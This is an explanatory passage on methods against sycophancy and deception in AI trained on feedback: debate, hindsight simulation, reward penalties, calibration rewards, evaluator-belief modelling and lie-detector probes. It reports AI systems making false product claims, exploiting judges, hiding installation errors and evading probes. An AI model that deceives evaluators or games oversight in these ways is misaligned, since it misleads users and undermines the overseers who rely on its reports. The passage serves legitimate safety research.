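In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that each side will expose the other's tricks, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not, but a tool marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

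| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one a preference model rated most convincing. More persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate, much as training on approval did to Wen and colleagues' evaluators. But more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) likewise found that models argued most persuasively for positions they held.

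Debate can reverse the effect of selecting for approval, at least where one of two answers is right and the judge can trust the quotations. But when Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing arguments about a sentence, in a single round, the raters' accuracy didn't improve. They may have ignored both arguments.

Khan and colleagues selected arguments without training the debaters, but later researchers did train theirs. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics in one experiment, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The paper also cites the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Its title suggests that debate may work less well with the weak model judges that would make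 it affordable.

Another 2026 paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gives a more favourable view of debate as a source of training labels. But it cites earlier work in which debate was the most successful of four methods of supervision, and all four worked less well as the supervised model became stronger. Debate also takes more work than a single judgement, since two models have to write several rounds of argument and somebody has to read them.

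### Judging after the outcome

A customer who has unpacked a television knows whether it has 8K resolution, whatever the assistant claimed. Liang and colleagues used this idea to retrain the shopping assistant that had learned to make false claims. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, and the evaluator compares conversations after seeing the simulated outcomes.

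The table shows the results for Llama 2, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Outcomes use the same scale as before, on which buying nothing scores 0.

| When the evaluator judged | Average rating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

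The simulator ignores the assistant's claims, so exaggerating can't improve the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the assistant no reason to mislead, and the small simulator worked nearly as well as the large one. But the assistant still influences what the customer buys, so if the simulator regularly overrated some product, training could favour steering customers towards it.

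Simulated customers liked the honest, hindsight-trained assistant much less, which might worry a company that competes on satisfaction, but the real customers described earlier hardly noticed a difference at first. Once they knew the outcome, they still rated it 3.71 out of 5, and only 23 per cent regretted their purchase, compared with 64 per cent for the other assistant. The honesty also carried over to other tasks. On one test of invented facts, Llama 3 scored 0.41 before training, 0.38 after training on immediate feedback and 0.52 after training with hindsight.

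Hindsight helps only when somebody sees the outcome. In the study with real customers, those who didn't buy anything got no further information, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had talked them out of a good product. Training on such feedback could favour answers that discourage people, as it did with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant. A simulation can show what would have happened, but real customers seldom find out.

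Some consequences also take too long to appear. Liang and colleagues measure a user's benefit as a sum of rewards over time, in which each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If the evaluator sees *N* steps beyond the conversation, the error in comparing two policies is at most a fraction

$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of the largest possible difference between them. With γ = 0.9, seeing 50 steps reduces this limit to 0.5 per cent. With γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, it is still 60 per cent. A developer can soon learn whether a restaurant recommendation was good, but may wait decades to learn the same about pension advice. Simulating the decades would be quicker, but the feedback would then depend on how well the simulator predicts them.

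### Correcting the reward for agreement

Developers who know that a reward favours some trait can subtract points from answers that show it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest subtraction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts that contain a user's mistaken belief, and require that the trained policy agree with the mistake no more often than the starting policy did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary trained policy.

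The solution follows from the earlier result that training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀, the ratio of the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Reshuffling probabilities among the agreeing answers, or among the correcting ones, would move the policy further from the ordinary trained one without reducing agreement. The closest policy therefore changes only the balance between the two groups. Subtracting λ points from every agreeing answer multiplies its weight by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. To cancel the increase, this factor must equal *m*₀/*m*₁, which gives

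$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

For example, if training at β = 10 would double the odds of agreement, the penalty is log(2)/10, or about 0.07 points. If training would make agreement rarer, the penalty is zero.

To apply the penalty, developers must know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. They can plant mistakes in questions with known answers, but detecting endorsement is harder, because an answer may endorse a belief by what it leaves out, and a policy can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version that uses the same penalty for all prompts. They didn't test either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy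 in best-of-*N* sampling. The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy that the starting model already had.

The same formula also gives a penalty for the assured tone. When the reward model can't recognise correct answers, a penalty of 0.09 removes the tone's lead and brings it back to 20 per cent of answers. When the reward model can recognise them, the tone barely becomes more common overall, so the formula gives a penalty of only 0.002 at β = 10. With that penalty, about 83 per cent of the remaining wrong answers would still have the tone. A penalty on answers that are both assured and wrong would fix this, but a developer who could identify those answers could penalise errors directly.

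A penalty also discourages only the trait it targets, so another trait may become more common instead, as overconfidence did under the length penalty described earlier. Penalising confidence or agreement in general would make a model less useful when its confidence is justified or the user is right.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Instead of penalising confidence, developers can reward a model for stating the right amount of it. Suppose the model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. One suitable reward is

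$$y - (c - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is highest, at *p*², when *c* = *p*. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time earns an average of 0.49 if it states 70 per cent confidence and 0.40 if it claims certainty. It can earn more than 0.49 only by being right more often, which was not true of the programmers under Wen and colleagues' pay scheme.

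The reward works only if *y* records whether the answer is correct, because a model trained on approval learns to predict approval. In the worked example, evaluators approved 91 per cent of assured answers, though only 70 per cent were correct, so the model would get the most reward by stating 91 per cent confidence. Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model improved calibration, but developers need known answers to train such a model, and many of the questions people ask have no known answer.

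An assistant that states its confidence accurately can still deflect scrutiny in other ways. A shopping assistant, for example, could leave out that a vacuum cleaner is heavy. Readers may also misuse the confidence figure. In Jain and colleagues' study, the fact-checker's confidence was fairly well calibrated, yet people relied too much on its verdict when they saw the verdict and confidence together.

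### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and colleagues propose changing how developers infer rewards from evaluators' choices. Ordinary training treats a preference for a clean log as a preference for the events behind it. If developers knew what the evaluator believed had happened on seeing each log, they could look for values of the underlying events that would explain the choices. The model would then get no extra reward merely because the evaluator missed an error it had hidden.

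The choices may not settle those values, however. An evaluator's choices depend only on the average value of the events they believe possible. Developers can therefore add any adjustment *G*′ to the values without changing the predicted choices, as long as it averages to zero under every belief:

$$\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G'(s') = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

In the software example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the user thinks the two cases are equally likely and judges the log to be worth 11 points. The user's choices are consistent with each case being worth 11, but they are equally consistent with success being worth 21 with suppression and 1 without it, because both pairs of values average 11. A reward model that learned the second pair would encourage the assistant to suppress errors.

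Lang and colleagues tried the method in four simulated cases where ordinary training had picked the wrong policy. It found the best policy in three, although in one of these the values remained ambiguous and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. The researchers prove that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values when no ambiguity remains. Otherwise, values that fit all the evaluator's choices can produce a policy worse than the one from ordinary training.

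If developers correctly model what the people giving feedback believe, the method could remove the advantage of any trick that works through those beliefs. The main difficulty is finding out what those beliefs are, because they differ between people, and in complex tasks nobody forms a belief about everything that happened. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them. They also suggest combining a few fully informed judgements with many less informed ones when full information is available but takes a lot of effort to provide.

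### Lie detectors as a second signal

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studied using lie detectors to decide which answers need careful labelling. The detectors are activation probes that flag answers that seem deceptive. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the approach on models with 0.6 to 405 billion parameters. Flagged answers go to a careful, expensive evaluator and the rest go to a cheap one. Both evaluators were simulated, and the cheap one preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time, while the careful one preferred a flagged lie to the truth about 12 per cent of the time.

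Training tended to leave more deception when the detector caught fewer lies. With detectors that caught at least 90 per cent of lies, it produced mostly honest models. When the detector caught 99 per cent, 34 per cent of the smallest Llama model's answers were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14 per cent of the largest model's.

Part of the explanation is whether the reward model can distinguish the lies that the detector catches from those it misses. If it can't, it gives them all the same score, and with these evaluators truthful answers then win most comparisons once the detector catches about 38 per cent of lies. If it can, it goes on favouring the lies that the detector misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this preference weakened as detectors improved, because the training data then contained fewer undetected lies. A weak detector can therefore shift the reward towards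 the lies it misses, while a very good one leaves few examples from which the reward model can learn the difference.

Even a good detector can become impractical on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained the detector on one dataset and used it on another, it caught lies about as well but also flagged many truthful answers. With Qwen models, a detector set to catch 90 per cent of lies flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful answers, each of which would go to the expensive evaluator. A cheaper version of the method, which rejects every flagged answer without review, left about as much undetected deception as the original. But it also penalises truthful answers flagged by mistake, and the researchers didn't measure how the training affected the models' other abilities.

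The experiment was also simpler than real training in that every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and the conversation always contained the information needed to tell them apart. No probe for dishonesty can be expected to catch errors that the model doesn't recognise, so for those errors training still depends on an evaluator who can find the mistake.
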